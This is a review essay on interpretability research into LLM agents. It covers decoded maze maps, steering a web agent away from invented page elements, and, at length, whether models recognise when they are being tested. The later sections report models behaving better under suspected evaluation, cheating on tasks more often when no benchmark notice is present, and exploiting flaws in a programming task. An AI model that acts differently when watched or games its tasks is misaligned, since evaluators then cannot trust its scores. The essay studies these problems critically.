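Averaged over the five sizes, 57.9 per cent of the agent's mistakes were correct moves on the decoded map. The researchers attribute a substantial share of the failures to an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some mistakes would fit any map by chance. If only one of four directions is best, a random move fits 25 per cent of the time, and in open areas two directions are often equally good. In full mazes, where the agent makes most of its mistakes, the figure is 37.4 per cent, which is not far above chance.

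Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid 86.6 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 61.1 per cent on the largest. Together with the table, these figures imply that about 9 per cent of all moves on the smallest grids fit only the real grid and about 1 per cent fit only the decoded map. On the largest grids, both shares are about 13 per cent. If the agent were acting on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than the real grid. On small grids, at least, they fit the real grid better, so the network must have better information than the probe extracts.

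Arghal and colleagues blame the choice of a single position for each object. When they allowed for the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions, the agent's moves fit the decoded maps better than they fit the real grid. But each added position makes a move more likely to count as correct by chance, so the improvement means little without a comparison with positions chosen at random near the true ones.

The researchers also tried activation patching on 7-by-7 grids. They built pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal had moved, so that no move was best in both, and kept the pairs that the agent solved. Then they copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it when the copied activations were at the grid tokens or just before the action. In a control where the best move was the same in both grids,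 the agent's move stayed the same in all 144 attempts.

Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is almost the same as replacing the grid in the prompt, so it gives little evidence about where the decision arises. The failure of single-layer replacements is more informative. Other tokens can attend to the grid at every layer, so changing one layer may leave much of the old information in place. In Leela Zero, by contrast, replacing one channel in five layers was enough to make the program respond to a stone that wasn't there. The probes show that GPT-OSS-20B's activations contain a rough map, but nobody has shown that the agent uses the part that the probes decode.

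### Clicking on things that aren't there

Researchers can calculate the correct move in a maze, but this is harder on a website. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure that is easy to recognise there. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carried out tasks on live websites and received a list of the available actions at every step. In 32.6 per cent of 2,071 actions, the model named a page element that was not on the list. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's website, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

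The first analysis compared how failing and valid actions form from layer to layer. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step, where activations are turned into words, to the activations of earlier layers. In failing cases, the decoded text in later layers converged on words such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore", and the Chinese word for "search" often appeared before the English one. In valid cases, it converged on text from the page. The model therefore seems to choose a generally sensible strategy without checking whether the website allows it.

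A linear probe could predict the failure before the model had written anything. Given one failing action and one valid one, the probe had a 0.80 chance of scoring the failing one higher. It did better once the model had begun to write the element's name. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model's choice is already fixed by the end of the prompt. But the failing and valid actions come from different pages, so the probe might instead be detecting pages where the model tends to fail, perhaps those with no search box or an unusually long list of actions. Predicting failures from those page properties alone would show how much the activations add.

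### Correcting an error without explaining it

Aghzal and colleagues then changed the activations. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Earlier research had traced some invented facts to feed-forward layers that outweighed the attention heads, so the researchers tried to rebalance the two. They also used the direction found by a probe as a steering vector.

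| Intervention | Failing actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of heads and feed-forward layers | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Steering | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Same steering, list of actions in another format | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Steering at twice the strength | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The first intervention, the best of dozens of combinations, would reduce failures by only about 1.3 percentage points overall (0.326 × 8.9 − 0.674 × 2.4), because valid actions are about twice as common as failing ones. Steering would reduce failures from 32.6 to about 9.5 per cent of actions, but it would have caused half of the remaining failures.

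Steering is the study's most successful result, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 41 failing actions and 129 valid ones (35 out of 41 is 85.4 per cent). An action counts as corrected if it is anywhere on the list, whether or not it helps with the task, and the researchers did not report whether the steered agent finished more tasks. When they replaced the list's data format with a numbered list, the share of failures that the same vector corrected fell by 27 percentage points, so the direction evidently depends partly on how the prompt presents the actions.

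Attempts to find the cause were less successful. Amplifying one feed-forward layer or adding noise to one attention head could make valid actions fail, but the results were mostly garbled strings, whereas the natural failures are well-formed names of things that might exist on another website. Damaging a component can evidently cause a different kind of error from the one being studied. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help either, since most of the features that best separated failing from valid actions were related to irrelevant words.

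The researchers also looked for the part of the prompt that leads the model to write "Search". Adding noise to the activations for the list of actions lowered the probability of that word to 0.33, compared with 0.67 when they added noise to the task description. Restoring the original activations in layer 27 raised the probability by 0.36, practically all of the loss. But this is the last of the model's 28 layers, and its activations directly determine the next word, so restoring them was bound to recover the probability. The experiment shows that the list matters, but not which property of the list leads the model to search for something that isn't on it.

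Even the list's influence varies. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before, and it copied the name from its own history when noise made the list unreadable.

### Two runs that cannot be compared

Aghzal and colleagues wanted to patch activations from successful runs into failing ones, but the two kinds of run come from different websites, tasks and histories. They therefore tried to make pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list of options and running the agent again. The agent then chose a nonexistent element in only 38 per cent of cases. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action 28 per cent of the time, and the pages they had reached shared only about half their words. The researchers conclude that such runs can't serve as pairs.

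That is true of the later steps, but they may be giving up too soon on the first one. At that step, the page, the task and the history are still identical, and only one entry in the list is missing. The 38 per cent in which the agent then failed are close to minimal pairs. Researchers could replace the entry with an irrelevant one of the same length, so that the tokens line up, and patch activations between the two versions. For later steps, they could save the pages and feed both versions the same history, much as Liu and Borisyuk made all their maze agents repeat one agent's actions. This would be somewhat less realistic, since a live website responds to what the agent does.

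Aghzal and colleagues conclude that current tools can detect the agent's decision before it acts and steer it away from the error, but can't explain how it makes that decision. They think the tools fail because they assume a few components at one moment are responsible, while an agent's decision depends on many components and on a history that keeps changing. They call for sparse autoencoders trained on agents' own runs and for test cases where the cause of a failure is known. The evidence comes from one small model and one kind of failure, so it doesn't show that such failures always depend on many components and a changing history. Steering worked at one layer, which is some evidence that at least the outcome depends on a simple direction in the model's activations.

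### Does the model think it is being tested?

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour in staged situations, for example by giving an agent a chance to cheat or help a criminal. The results are misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. This recognition may not appear in the model's reasoning, so researchers have begun to look for it in the activations. Anthropic describes this work in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

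The basic method compares activations on texts that resemble tests with activations on texts that resemble ordinary use. A consistent difference may represent being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic's researchers used pairs of statements that introduced a scenario as fictional or real. They also compared versions of the network and found that test-related features from a sparse autoencoder became active more often over the course of post-training. Changing the activations made the model mention tests less often.

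When Anthropic inhibited the representations of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, it became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse. Other tests showed little effect. The model may behave somewhat worse when it doesn't suspect a test, which would make the ordinary results too favourable. The system card also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, and that it would do the same with real criminals. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it should not be very difficult to find out which explanation is right.

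*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't require researchers to collect two kinds of text. One copy of a language model is trained to describe activations in words, and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Such checks are necessary because the training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activations, whether or not they are true. The first copy might also recognise a typical test scenario from the activations and describe a suspicion that Opus 4.6 didn't have.

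Later system cards report these unspoken suspicions of being tested. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured them separately from what the model writes and found them in about 29 per cent of the main behavioural tests, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic again describes awareness of tests and grading as significant and notes that the model doesn't always express it.

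The newest card covers Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how its figures were produced. An automated investigator examines each test transcript using tools that read the model's activations, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the model's suspicion that it is being tested to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

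The definition is stricter than "the model suspects a test", so the 43 per cent can't be compared with the 29 per cent for Mythos Preview. The 43 per cent also depends on a judge's interpretation of the readings. cheema objects that the card gives little information about how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, including the direction or size of the change. Even if a model refuses a request because it suspects a test, it might have refused anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would have to change the suspicion and observe what the model does, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6.

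In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that behaviour-based training and testing can't be relied on to catch a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, but say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for such failures. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect explanations among the risks, and treat mechanistic methods as one source of evidence to combine with behavioural tests. The Opus 4.6 result is evidence of this kind. It gives some reason to distrust good test scores, but doesn't show how the model would behave in real use.

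### What else differs between a test and real use

Test scenarios usually differ from ordinary requests in many ways besides being tests. They are often tidy, with invented companies and an early moral dilemma, while real work comes with typos, long files and irrelevant detail. Tests of dangerous behaviour also mention crime and deception more often. A difference in activations between the two sets will reflect all of these features.

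Suppose one activation rises by 0.2 when the model suspects a test and by 1 when the text is tidy. If 90 per cent of the test texts and 10 per cent of the real ones are tidy, the averages differ by

0.2 + 1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.0.

Style accounts for 0.8 of that. A probe based on this activation would separate the two sets well, but it would mostly detect tidy writing. If researchers chose the texts so that half of each set was tidy, the difference would shrink to 0.2, and all of it would come from the suspicion. However, researchers can only balance properties they have thought of.

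Topic is more troublesome because it can also distort the results of interventions. If the test texts contain more harmful requests, the direction may partly represent harm. Inhibiting it could then make the model more helpful to criminals simply because the model recognises harmful requests less well. A balanced comparison would include harmless tests and harmful requests from real use. The explanation based on suspicion would be more convincing if the direction still separated tests from real use among harmless texts, and if inhibiting it still changed how the model handled harmful ones.

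Pairs of statements such as those for Sonnet 4.5 have nearly identical wording, which avoids most differences in style and topic. However, they vary the text's description of itself. A model that reads that a scenario is fictional may represent fiction, which also occurs when a real user asks for a short story. A model that infers from small clues that it is being tested may also represent this differently from one that is told so.

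peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a closely matched pair to measure behaviour. The test was an environment with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, and the only change was an extra line at the start of the prompt, which said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The figures for Fable 5.1 were 57 and 53 per cent, so the line does not reduce cheating in every model.

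In a less controlled comparison, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments that peralice and colleagues designed to tempt it, but it did exploit flaws in an ordinary programming task. This might mean that it recognises artificial temptations without being told. But the tasks also differ in many other ways, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

These experiments did not record activations, but the extra line would be a good starting point for doing so. Researchers could compare the activations it produces with those from a control line of the same length about, say, a computer speed benchmark. They could then test whether the resulting direction also separates staged environments from ordinary tasks when neither prompt mentions a benchmark. If not, the direction probably represents the statement that there is a test rather than the model's own recognition of one.
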